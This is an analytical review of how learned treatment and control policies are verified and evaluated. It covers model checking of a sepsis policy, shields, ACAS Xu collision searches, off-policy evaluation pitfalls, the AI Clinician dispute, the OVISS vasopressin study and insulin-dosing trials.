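
Gross illustrates this with a four-state toy model of sepsis treatment. The patient starts in state 0, may pass through state 1, and ends in survival or death.

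| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | state 1 (70%) or survival (30%) |
| 0 | a1 | state 1 (40%) or death (60%) |
| 1 | a0 | survival (80%) or death (20%) |

A policy that always chooses a0 has a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Starting with a1 gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Every other policy has a survival probability between these two, so 0.86 is the highest any treatment can achieve in this model.

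Adding up the paths by hand is impossible in larger models, where patients can return to earlier states and the number of paths may be infinite. Software instead treats the probability of surviving from each state, x(s), as an unknown and solves the equations

x(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′|s) x(s′), with x(survival) = 1 and x(death) = 0

Suppose that at each step a patient in state 1 had a 50% chance of staying there, a 40% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of dying. Then x(1) = 0.5 x(1) + 0.4, so x(1) is still 0.8, however long the patient stays. To find the best result any policy can achieve, the software replaces the policy's choice in each state with the action that has the highest value.

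This technique is called probabilistic model checking. Researchers can also use it to study what happens along the way, by writing questions in a logic called PCTL. The logic has an "eventually" operator, for events that happen at some point, and an "until" operator, for conditions that must hold until an event happens. If state 1 stands for severe organ failure, researchers can use "until" to ask how likely it is that a patient survives without first having severe organ failure. The probability is 30% for the policy that always chooses a0 and zero for one that starts with a1.

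### A sepsis policy with the best possible score

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects neural-network policies to Storm, a program that does these calculations up to a small numerical error. The tool runs the network on the starting state to get its action, adds every state that action could lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It therefore builds only the part of the model that the policy can reach.

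Gross later applied the tool to the simulated ICU-Sepsis benchmark. The model has 717 states, including an artificial starting state that sends patients to different conditions as often as they occurred at admission. It has the usual 25 actions and 47 features. Storm first calculated the limits on what any policy could do:

| Outcome in the model | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
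| Survival | 63.3% | 87.51% |
| Survival without ever having a SOFA score in the top quarter | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| Reaching a state with both SOFA and lactate in the top quarter | 20.5% | 41.5% |

A network trained on this model reached the maximum survival probability of 87.51%. It chose no treatment in 32.4% of the states, the maximum fluid level without vasopressors in 20.4%, and the second-highest fluid level without vasopressors in 14.9%.

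Patients visit some states far more often than others, so counting states can be misleading. The policy chose maximum fluids and maximum vasopressors together in only 2.8% of states, but according to the Markov chain, about 10% of patients would receive this treatment at some point. Over half would receive maximum fluids without vasopressors at least once, and 21.6% would survive without receiving either drug.

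### Has the policy learned a dosing habit?

To find out which inputs the policy depended on, Gross used feature pruning, which sets all the weights leading out of one input to zero so that the network behaves as if that input were always 0. Gross pruned one input at a time, each time rebuilding the Markov chain and recalculating the survival probability. Pruning the input for the fluid dose from the previous four hours lowered the survival probability the most. Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values, also ranked this dose first in 93.4% of states.

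Gross then labelled each state with its most important input so that logical queries could refer to that input. The probability of reaching a state where the previous fluid dose mattered most was 1, but this adds little because nearly every state has that label. It would be more informative to query how many patients pass only through such states from admission to the end of their stay.

Gross concludes that the policy may simply continue or adjust the last dose, but the 93.4% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

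Neither method shows how the policy uses the previous dose. It might repeat the dose, reverse it, or use it to recognise a certain kind of patient. A simple test would be to compare the previous fluid level with the chosen one in each state. Removing inputs one at a time can also make the patient's condition look less important than it is. Many of the 47 features carry overlapping information about organ function, so the network can lose one and rely on the others. Pruning all of these features together would allow a fairer comparison with the dose.

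Another possible explanation is how the network was trained. It first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had calculated from the transition probabilities alone, without medical measurements. It then practised for 25,000 episodes, during which the software replaced any action that was not optimal. Its perfect score therefore shows that it can store a known solution. To reproduce that solution, the network only had to tell about 700 fixed lists of features apart, and the previous dose may have been a convenient way to do so.

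Each state in this model represents a cluster of similar records, and the network receives the cluster's average features. After the policy gives a dose, the simulated patient moves to a new cluster. The "previous dose" the network then sees is the average dose that clinicians had given to patients in that cluster, not the dose the policy has just given. The two doses will often be similar, but the model doesn't guarantee that they match.

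Reliance on the last dose could be sensible in a hospital. Clinicians may give more fluid to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, so the dose can carry information that is missing from the rest of the record. A policy without memory also needs the last dose as an input to avoid abrupt changes in dosing. However, once the policy chooses the doses, this input no longer reflects a clinician's judgement. A policy that had learned to treat a high dose as a sign of severe illness could then respond to its own earlier choices. This seems a good reason to worry about using such a policy on patients, although the benchmark can't show whether the problem would occur. Researchers could start by giving the network real patient records, changing only the previous dose, and measuring how much its recommendation changes.

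### How well does the model represent patients?

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) estimates the benchmark's transition probabilities by counting. If clinicians gave a treatment 100 times in one cluster and 30 of those patients moved to a given other cluster, the estimated probability of that move is 30%. Like any average from hospital records, this estimate can reflect who received the treatment as well as what the treatment did.

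Many treatments are too rare in a given cluster for their results to be estimated reliably, so the model includes a treatment in a cluster only if it occurs there more than 20 times. If a policy chooses any other treatment, the model uses the average result of the included ones. This avoids estimates based on too few cases, but it also hides dangerous choices. Suppose clinicians almost always treated the patients in one cluster aggressively. A policy that withheld treatment there would be evaluated using the average result of aggressive treatment.

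This helps explain why choosing among the 25 actions at random gives 78% survival in the model, the same as the clinicians' estimated policy. It also means 63.3% isn't a realistic limit on how much harm bad treatment could do.

The maximum survival rate depends on the same threshold. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered the threshold from 20 to 5, the maximum rose from 88% to 96%, compared with 77% survival in the records. They suspect that the optimal policy was exploiting rare treatments that happened to be followed by good outcomes. Storm could calculate either maximum accurately, but that would not show which model is closer to the truth.

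Small errors in the model can add up. If the probability of any set of next states is wrong by at most ε at each step, the calculated survival probability after T steps can be wrong by as much as

1 − (1 − ε)^T

An average stay under the optimal policy lasts about 11 steps. With an error of ε = 0.01 at each step, the total error could reach 10.5 percentage points, which is about as large as the difference between the clinicians and the optimal policy. The real errors at each step are probably larger for rare treatments, because an estimate of 80% from 21 records has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The formula gives the worst case, and errors in different states may partly cancel, but an optimal policy tends to choose treatments whose results the model overestimates.

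Clustering also discards history. The model gives every patient in a cluster the same future, whether they are recovering or getting worse. The tool likewise can only verify policies that depend on the current state alone. Researchers can add history to the state to avoid this, but the model quickly grows. Recording the last treatment would increase the number of states from 716 to as many as 17,900, and recording the last two would increase it to as many as 447,500.

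### Blocking actions with a shield

Researchers can also use a model to restrict a policy. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any action that breaks a rule. If A_safe(s) is the set of allowed actions in state s, the shielded policy is:

- π(s), if π(s) is in A_safe(s)
- another action from A_safe(s), otherwise

In the four-state example, a shield that blocks a1 guarantees 86% survival whatever the network outputs. The guarantee depends on someone having correctly worked out which actions to allow. Gross used a shield during training that allowed only the optimal actions, which was possible because Storm had already solved the model. A hospital with that solution could use Storm's table of actions and wouldn't need the network for those states.

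Shields are more useful when the rule they enforce is simpler than the whole task. A hospital might not know the best dose for a patient but still be able to set a maximum. A shield enforcing that maximum would prevent overdoses but not underdoses. It would also complicate interpretation, because whenever the shield changed the dose, an explanation of the network wouldn't explain what the patient received. Staff would need to see both the network's choice and the replacement.

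### Finding collisions by working backwards

Aviation offers a better test of verification because physics describes how aircraft move much more accurately than hospital records describe how patients respond. ACAS Xu helps an unmanned aircraft avoid another aircraft by giving it one of five instructions: turn left or right, either weakly or strongly, or do nothing. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the original design stored its policy in tables of over 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. A proposed replacement used 45 neural networks that took up about 3 megabytes.

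Early work on these networks mostly checked single decisions. One such check was whether the system orders a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network can pass this check and still cause a collision, because safety depends on how the aircraft moves and what the system orders next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so a computer could run the networks on every relevant combination. They started from every near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier positions from which the networks would have ordered the turn that led to the near-collision. If this search reached a position outside the system's operating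 range of about 60,000 feet, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

The search found such paths in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding, the original networks failed too, even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every instruction and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into danger.

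Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations of aircraft at the same height and found no near-collision in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than about 452 feet per second. The backward search found one at about 882 feet per second.

In a narrower case, where the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system provably has no near-collisions under the same assumptions. The proof required 3.7 million checks and took 32 minutes. It applies only if the aircraft uses the rounded system, because rounding an input can change the instruction the original networks would give. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, so a full guarantee would need to cover the time in between.

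Other researchers have proved more about simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified designs inspired by early versions of the real systems. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on a set of vertical manoeuvres that earlier researchers had proved safe. If a network always stays within such a set, the proof can cover unlimited time. The set works like a shield's list of allowed actions, except that the proof establishes in advance that the network never needs correcting.

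### The size of policies that researchers can verify

Many controllers act on continuous measurements, so verification tools can't check every state one by one. They follow a whole region of states instead. They start with a box that contains every allowed starting state, calculate a second box that must contain every possible next state, and repeat the calculation from each new box. If no box touches an unsafe region, the controller is safe for the number of steps calculated.

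The boxes calculated to contain the possible next states are usually larger than necessary. Suppose a state x lies between 0 and 1 and the controller subtracts half of it. The next state must lie between 0 and 0.5. A tool that calculates the ranges of x and x/2 separately, ignoring the link between them, gets a range from −0.5 to 1. Splitting the original range in half and treating each part separately narrows the result to between −0.25 and 0.75. More splitting gives a tighter range but takes longer, and over many steps the excess can grow until the boxes are useless.

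Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combined splitting with a way to keep track of such links. They tested their tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems, with these results among them:

| Controlled system | State variables | Neurons in each hidden layer | Simulated time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a rigid body | 6 | 64, 64, 64 | 3 s | proved |
| Simple car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | proved |
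| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 256, 256 | 40 s | undecided |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 64, 64, 64 | 5 s | undecided |

The requirements were true for eight of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER proved them for six of those eight. None of the five other tools settled the drone or docking problems. A system may be safe even when a tool can't decide, because a box that is too large can touch an unsafe region that the real system never enters.

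Training can make a controller easier to verify. Two of the problems used networks of the same size to steer a robot around an obstacle. CLIPPER took 865 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 106 seconds to verify the one trained to resist misleading inputs.

Researchers can verify much larger networks if they check them separately from the system they control. But correct single decisions don't guarantee a safe trajectory, as the collision-avoidance networks showed. Cameras add another difficulty. Akinwande and colleagues describe earlier work on an emergency-braking system whose state consisted only of the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The controller received images, so researchers used another network to generate an image for each distance. Their method still left 38.7% of the states undecided, and a proof for the remaining states would cover only the generated images,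 not everything a real camera might see.

### What exactly does a proof cover?

A proof about a policy applies to a particular network, a model of its environment, a set of starting states, a stated requirement and often a time limit. Changing any of these can make the proof irrelevant, as happened with a simulated taxi in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026).

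In this study, language models wrote the weights of small neural networks instead of training them. Each network controlled a taxi that had to carry passengers across a five-by-five grid and refuel along the way. The model checker Storm showed that six of the networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross tested the same six on three jobs, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two always failed. These two made mistakes in states reached after the second job, which the original requirement didn't cover.

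A policy can choose correctly in most states and still fail its requirement, so the requirement itself has to be checked. In another test, the taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met this requirement with probability 0. Two networks written for the simpler task of just completing both jobs chose optimally in only about 39% of states and succeeded every time. Their errors were in states that didn't affect the result, while the more accurate network made at least one error that its taxi could not avoid encountering.

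## Can past records and trials show that following a policy is safe?

A proof about a sepsis policy is only as reliable as the model of patients it assumes. Off-policy evaluation can avoid such a model by using records of real patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the policy would have. Usually, very few patients' treatment matches the policy throughout a long stay, and those patients tend to be less ill than the rest. Records can therefore justify a trial, but they rarely show that a policy is safe. The best trial evidence for doses chosen by learned policies concerns insulin, where mistakes show up within hours.

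### Reweighting old records

The usual method is importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight:

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

Here π is the policy under evaluation, π_b is the clinicians' behaviour policy, and the product runs over every step of the stay. A patient whose treatment the policy favours more than clinicians did gets a large weight. If the policy would never have chosen one of the recorded actions, the weight is zero. The simplest estimate of the policy's value is the average of wG over all patients, where G is a patient's total reward. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead:

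V = Σ wG / Σ w

Suppose a policy always recommends the same action in a given state, and clinicians choose that action half the time. The probability that a 13-step record matches the policy at every step is then (1/2)¹³, or 1/8,192. Among 3,000 patients, the expected number of matching records is 0.37, and there is a 69% chance that no record matches. If none matches, the weighted formula is zero divided by zero.

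If one patient does match, that patient's weight is 8,192. Suppose the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. If the patient survived, the simple estimate would be 8,192 × 100 / 3,000, or about 273, although no policy can score above 100. The weighted estimate would be exactly 100, which would imply that every patient survives under the policy. If the patient died, the weighted estimate would be −100. Gottesman and colleagues found the same problem with real sepsis records, where the unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

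The effective sample size warns of this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are the same. If one of 100 patients has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9, so the 100 records carry roughly as much information as four.

Short stays match more easily than long ones. In a test set of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 across the whole test set. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. In theory the weights make up for this, since in the example a 13-step match counts 1,024 times as much as a 3-step match, but they can't do so if no long stay matches.

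A policy that spreads its probability over several treatments keeps more of the records. Sun and Tang soften their policies before evaluating them, so that 10% of the time the policy does what clinicians would do. In the example, a disagreement then multiplies the weight by 0.1 instead of 0. For large datasets, this raises the effective sample size from one per 8,192 patients to about one per 2,240, which is still very small. Softening also means the evaluated policy isn't quite the one a hospital would use.

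Sun and Tang estimated scores for many candidate policies on a scale with a maximum of 100. The estimates were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew, so Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before selecting policies. One of the policies they selected for four-hour steps scored 94.9, with an effective sample size of 162 and a confidence interval from 92.5 to 96.7. The clinicians' score of 94.1 is within that interval, so the policy could be slightly better or slightly worse than the clinicians.

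### How withholding treatment can look safe

Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating anyone seemed to do better than every other policy, including the clinicians' own, when they used one of their weighted estimators. When evaluating that policy, the estimator gives zero weight to any patient who ever received fluids or a vasopressor, so the estimate comes entirely from patients whom clinicians saw no need to treat.

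In the earlier example of 200 patients, clinicians treat 20 of the 100 mildly ill patients and 80 of the 100 severely ill ones. Treatment lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among the severely ill and leaves it at 5% among the mildly ill.

| | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual practice | 24.5% |
| Never treating, true result | 32.5% |
| Never treating, estimated with severity in the records | 32.5% |
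| Never treating, estimated without severity in the records | 16% |

If the records include severity, the 20 untreated severe patients get a weight of 5 each, so they represent all 100 severe patients. If the records don't include it, every untreated patient gets a weight of 2, and most of them are mildly ill. Never treating then appears to reduce deaths by a third, when it would actually increase them by a third.

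Recording severity solves the problem for a single decision but not for a long stay. Suppose clinicians decide afresh whether to treat at each of 13 steps, with the same odds each time. A mild patient has a 5.5% chance of never being treated, and a severe patient has less than one chance in a billion. Among 1,500 patients of each kind, about 82 mild patients and no severe ones would match a policy of never treating, so the estimated death rate would be about 5%. The effective sample size would be a reasonable 82, because the formula doesn't account for the missing severe patients. Comparing the severity of the matching patients with that of everyone else would show that they are missing.

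A policy's estimated performance can be too high even if the policy doesn't withhold treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that some patients die despite the best available care. These deaths count against the clinicians, but hardly at all against a policy that would have treated those patients differently. Survivors whom the policy would have treated differently also hardly count, so the estimate is too high only if the policy disagrees with clinicians more often about patients who die than about those who survive. A policy trained to avoid treatments associated with death may well do so.

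Confounding can also make a policy recommend too much treatment. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) trained sepsis policies that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians gave such patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the learning algorithm or required several networks to agree.

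The researchers' explanation is that families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures, and the data didn't include those decisions. When the data show that vasopressors were stopped and the patient died, an algorithm can easily infer that continuing them would have helped. No improvement in the algorithm would fix this. The researchers noticed the problem by plotting recommendations against time to death and asking why clinicians did something different. This is a good reason to describe a policy even when nobody can evaluate it properly.

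### The AI Clinician dispute

Komorowski and colleagues developed the AI Clinician, presented in 2018, on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 from 128 other hospitals. By weighted importance sampling, its policy scored 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, and the clinicians scored 56.9. Ignoring discounting, 84.5 corresponds to about 92% survival, whereas about 84% of the group actually survived. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's recommendations. The team then planned to trial the system in UK hospitals, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*.

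Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had published their warnings a few months earlier. One warning was about graphs that plot mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. These graphs tend to be U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap is zero, and the AI Clinician's were too. Gottesman and colleagues drew them for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating. All were U-shaped, and the graphs for vasopressors were indistinguishable across the three policies.

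This is partly because sicker patients get higher doses, which is the same confounding that distorts agreement scores. Most of the dose levels are also tiny compared with the largest doses clinicians gave, so almost any recommendation looks like zero on the graph.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician. In its published results, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions its developers built. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, and that their policy couldn't have the same bias because it recommended more vasopressors than clinicians gave. This shows that the policy wasn't simply withholding treatment, but they didn't address the problem that deaths drop out of the estimate whenever the policy disagrees with the clinicians. An average dose also can't show what the policy recommends for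 the sickest patients.

The developers added that in 513 of the 750 patient groups, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment, so the policy mostly avoided untested actions. This is a sensible precaution, but a sequence of common actions can still be very rare. If 20% of clinicians agreed with the policy at every step, the chance of matching it for 13 steps in a row would be less than one in a billion.

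A simulation of 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This supports the model as a summary of what clinicians did, but provides little evidence about what would happen if they did something else.

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, using one-hour steps. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and a single hand-picked patient. They also found the case odd, because the patient's own clinicians had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressors. The objection is fair, but anyone with the AI Clinician's own table of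 recommendations could have settled the matter better by listing the groups with low blood pressure and counting those for which it recommends no treatment.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy could be interpreted. The developers had ranked the inputs that best predicted whether the policy would give each drug, and concluded that its decisions were clinically interpretable. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that copies clinicians except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The developers replied that their ranking would expose such a policy, but conceded that it can't explain the advice for an individual patient. The ranking would show that other illnesses affect the policy's decisions, but not that the policy responds to them by stopping treatment.

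Both sides agreed that the system wasn't ready for patients. The developers described it as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and a later randomised trial tested a similar strategy. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) review the trial in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. It compared earlier vasopressors and less fluid with a more liberal use of fluid. Mortality was similar, and the organisers stopped the trial early because a difference had become unlikely. The average strategy therefore doesn't seem to provide a large benefit, so any such benefit would have to come from tailoring doses to each patient, which the trial didn't test. This comparison is possible only because the AI Clinician's developers described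 what their policy does as well as how it scored.

### A sedation policy judged by three admissions

Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent delirium in intensive care. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to choose the drug's dose every six hours. They evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling and with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward under the policy and averages the predictions.

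| | Original hospital | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 2,531 | 274 |
| Effective sample size | 3.33 | 8.00 |
| Importance sampling: policy | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) |
| Importance sampling: clinicians | 0.283 | −0.251 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation: policy | 0.390 | 0.186 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation: clinicians | −0.051 | −0.436 |

At the original hospital, the policy scores higher than the clinicians under one evaluation method but lower under the other. Lee and colleagues emphasise the fitted Q-evaluation, though they say that further evaluation is necessary. They also count the result on outside data as a strength, although it is based on the equivalent of eight admissions.

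The estimates for the clinicians' own policy are a reason to doubt the fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling needs no reweighting for this policy, so its estimate of 0.283 is essentially the patients' actual average result. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the same quantity at −0.051. Across the five parts the data was split into, its estimates ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while those from importance sampling stayed between 0.270 and 0.292. If both methods use the same reward scale, fitted Q-evaluation's error on the one policy that can be checked is nearly as large as the improvement it predicts.

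The policy recommended about half the sedative dose that clinicians gave. In the records, patients who developed delirium had received more of the drug on average than those who didn't. Lower doses may be better, but agitated patients also tend to need more sedation, and a policy trained on such records could learn to give less for that reason alone.

A Shapley analysis of the inputs doesn't help to decide between these explanations. It showed that the policy and the clinicians both relied mainly on oxygen supply, heart rate, temperature and platelet count. The policy would look reassuringly ordinary in this respect whether or not the lower doses were wise.

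### OVISS: when to add vasopressin

Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor for septic shock. Guidelines suggest adding a second drug, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays too low, but no randomised trial has established the best time to add it. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide when to start vasopressin. Every hour, the policy either starts vasopressin or waits. The reward combines survival in hospital with blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

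The researchers derived the policy from 3,608 patients at five hospitals in California. They tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the US. In the outside data, the policy and the clinicians compared as follows (the last four rows are medians at the moment of starting vasopressin):

| | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
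| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Weighted importance sampling estimated a 31-point reward advantage for the policy, with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated advantage was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129.

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked, hour by hour, whether the clinicians' decision agreed with the policy, and adjusted for recorded differences in illness and treatment. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). If this association were causal and applied to the whole stay, agreement would reduce a 40% risk of death to about 35%. Agreement was also associated with about half the odds of needing a kidney machine, but with no difference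 in the odds of needing a ventilator.

Clinicians can agree with the policy in many hours without following it overall, because an hour in which the policy advises waiting and the clinicians wait counts as agreement. At least 5,698 of the 10,217 patients never received vasopressin although the policy would have started it. Among 2,362 patients who received it and for whom the policy also advised it, only 14% got it in the hour the policy advised.

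The study checks for confounding more thoroughly than most. One check is the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in this group, a standard approximation converts the odds ratio to a risk ratio of R = √(1/0.81) = 1.11, and then

E = R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.46

An unrecorded variable could therefore explain the result if it changed the likelihood of both agreement with the policy and death by a factor of 1.46, in opposite directions. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a variable with smaller effects would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain. The records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

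The researchers also tested two associations that shouldn't exist if the adjustment works: whether agreement predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and whether a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock predicted mortality. The odds ratios were 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) and 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither is statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring. But 1.17 is almost as far from 1 as the main result in the other direction, so the tests could have missed a bias about as large as that result.

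The result also depends on some design choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for all parts of the reward, the association was no longer significant. After adjustment for differences between hospitals and intensive-care units, the odds ratio in the largest dataset was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

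A Shapley analysis ranked the time since the onset of shock, SOFA score, norepinephrine dose and lactate as the most important inputs. The ranking doesn't show whether high or low values favour starting vasopressin, but combined with the medians it gives a rule that doctors can question: start vasopressin in most patients, before the norepinephrine dose and organ damage have risen very far. Kalimouttou and colleagues could then compare this rule with an earlier trial of vasopressin, in which a subgroup with less severe shock may have benefited more. Someone designing a new trial would also know roughly which patients to enrol and when.

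The description also leaves open whether a simple rule would do as well as the policy. The three simple rules in the study did worse than the clinicians, but each is triggered only by a sign of serious illness, such as lactate above 4 or a norepinephrine dose above 0.7. The fixed two-hour rule from the confounding check is closer to the policy's general advice, and it showed no benefit. Tailoring the timing to each patient may therefore add some benefit, although the two-hour estimate could also be confounded.

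None of this can show whether earlier vasopressin saves lives. As the researchers acknowledge, patients who get it early may have more attentive doctors. A hospital that monitored patients more closely would give vasopressin earlier and have fewer deaths even if the drug did nothing, and the policy's inputs would look just as sensible.

### Silent running and simulated wards

Researchers can run a policy on live data before anyone acts on its advice. *Transforming sepsis management* describes this as silent deployment, in which the software makes predictions without alerting clinicians. This can catch practical faults that don't show up in old records. The AI Clinician's developers noted that their system had used some laboratory results before clinicians could have seen them. Silent deployment also shows how often the policy would disagree with current practice, and for which patients. Since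 nobody follows the advice, it can't show how the advice would affect patients.

A simulated ward tests the doctors as well as the policy. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), doctors examined a mannequin with sepsis in a mock intensive-care room, prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, and then received advice that was sometimes deliberately unsafe. A related paper, *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, concludes that most unsafe recommendations would be stopped. This is evidence about the team, and it supports keeping a doctor in charge. However, the researchers devised the unsafe advice, so it may have been easier to recognise than a real policy's mistakes.

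### Trials of learned insulin doses

Insulin dosing is a much easier case than sepsis treatment because staff can measure blood glucose several times a day, know the target range, and can correct a poor dose at the next meal.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They used a network that predicted patients' glucose to train the policy, which also learned to stay close to clinicians' doses. In a test on 40 past patients, the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. Experts who didn't know where the doses came from also rated them for effectiveness and safety. After further tests at another hospital and in a working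 hospital computer system, the researchers used the policy to treat patients.

That trial had 16 participants and no control group. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but glucose often falls when people enter hospital and doctors start adjusting their insulin, so the policy may not explain all of the improvement. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, but with only 16 patients, the true rate of such episodes could still be as high as 17%.

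A randomised trial of a different system, which had also learned to adjust insulin from hospital records, provides stronger evidence. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the system was noninferior to senior physicians, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The trial enrolled 149 adults at three centres in 2021 and 2022, and the system met this standard (epocrates, *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, 2025). Its patients spent slightly more time in the target range, with no significant difference in adverse events (2 Minute Medicine, *Artificial intelligence based clinical decision systems are safe and effective*). The main limits are that patients used the system for only five days and had relatively well-controlled diabetes (EMJ, *Is AI Safe and Effective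 in T2D Insulin Titration?*).

*A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (2024) reported a similar result for doses before meals. Care from physicians supported by the learning algorithm was noninferior to the best care that physicians provided without it.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents a learned insulin policy whose doses had not been given to any patient. The policy scored better than clinicians on past records. In a review by experts, its doses were off by an average of 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for the clinicians.

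Interpreting the network seems to have played little part in the decision to start these trials. The steps that Wang and colleagues list as leading to theirs are tests of prediction accuracy, comparisons of doses and expert review. The reviewers judged the actual doses recommended, which is closer to direct inspection than to any proxy. Consultant360's *AI-Based Insulin Decision System Matches Physician-Guided Therapy for Type 2 Diabetes* reports that physicians in the 149-patient trial were satisfied with the system's clarity, but this was a finding of the trial, not a condition for starting it.

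Sepsis policies haven't reached the same stage. Nguyen and colleagues found in May 2026 that most evidence on learned fluid strategies was still retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. In September, *From Protocols to Phenotypes* described most AI models for intensive care as still in development or validation.

Part of the reason is that such a trial would have to be large. If the OVISS policy lowered mortality from 40% to 35%, a trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. That is roughly 20 times as many as in the insulin trial. Doctors would also have to follow the policy's advice, which would have been to give vasopressin to nearly nine in ten patients in the OVISS records, whereas clinicians gave it to fewer than a third.

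## Do explanations help people predict a policy and reject its mistakes?

Doctors in a trial of a sepsis policy would have to decide which of its recommendations to follow. Many researchers hope that explanations will help people make such decisions well. In games and robot tasks, some explanations do help people predict what an agent will do. In intensive care, doctors refuse most grossly unsafe doses, but the main experiments don't show that explanations help them do so.

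### Trust, prediction and reliance

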